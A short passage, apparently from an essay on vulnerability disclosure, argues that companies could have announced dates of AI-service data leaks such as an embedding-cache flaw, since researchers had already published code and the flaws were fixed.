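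This reason is much weaker once the research is public. Trail of Bits, Gu and colleagues, McDonald and Bar Or, and Fahey all released code with their findings, so attackers could learn how the leaks worked without a company's announcement. OpenAI had already fixed its embedding cache when Gu and colleagues published in February 2025. A short notice giving the dates would have helped attackers little, and it would have let customers work out which of their documents had been exposed.
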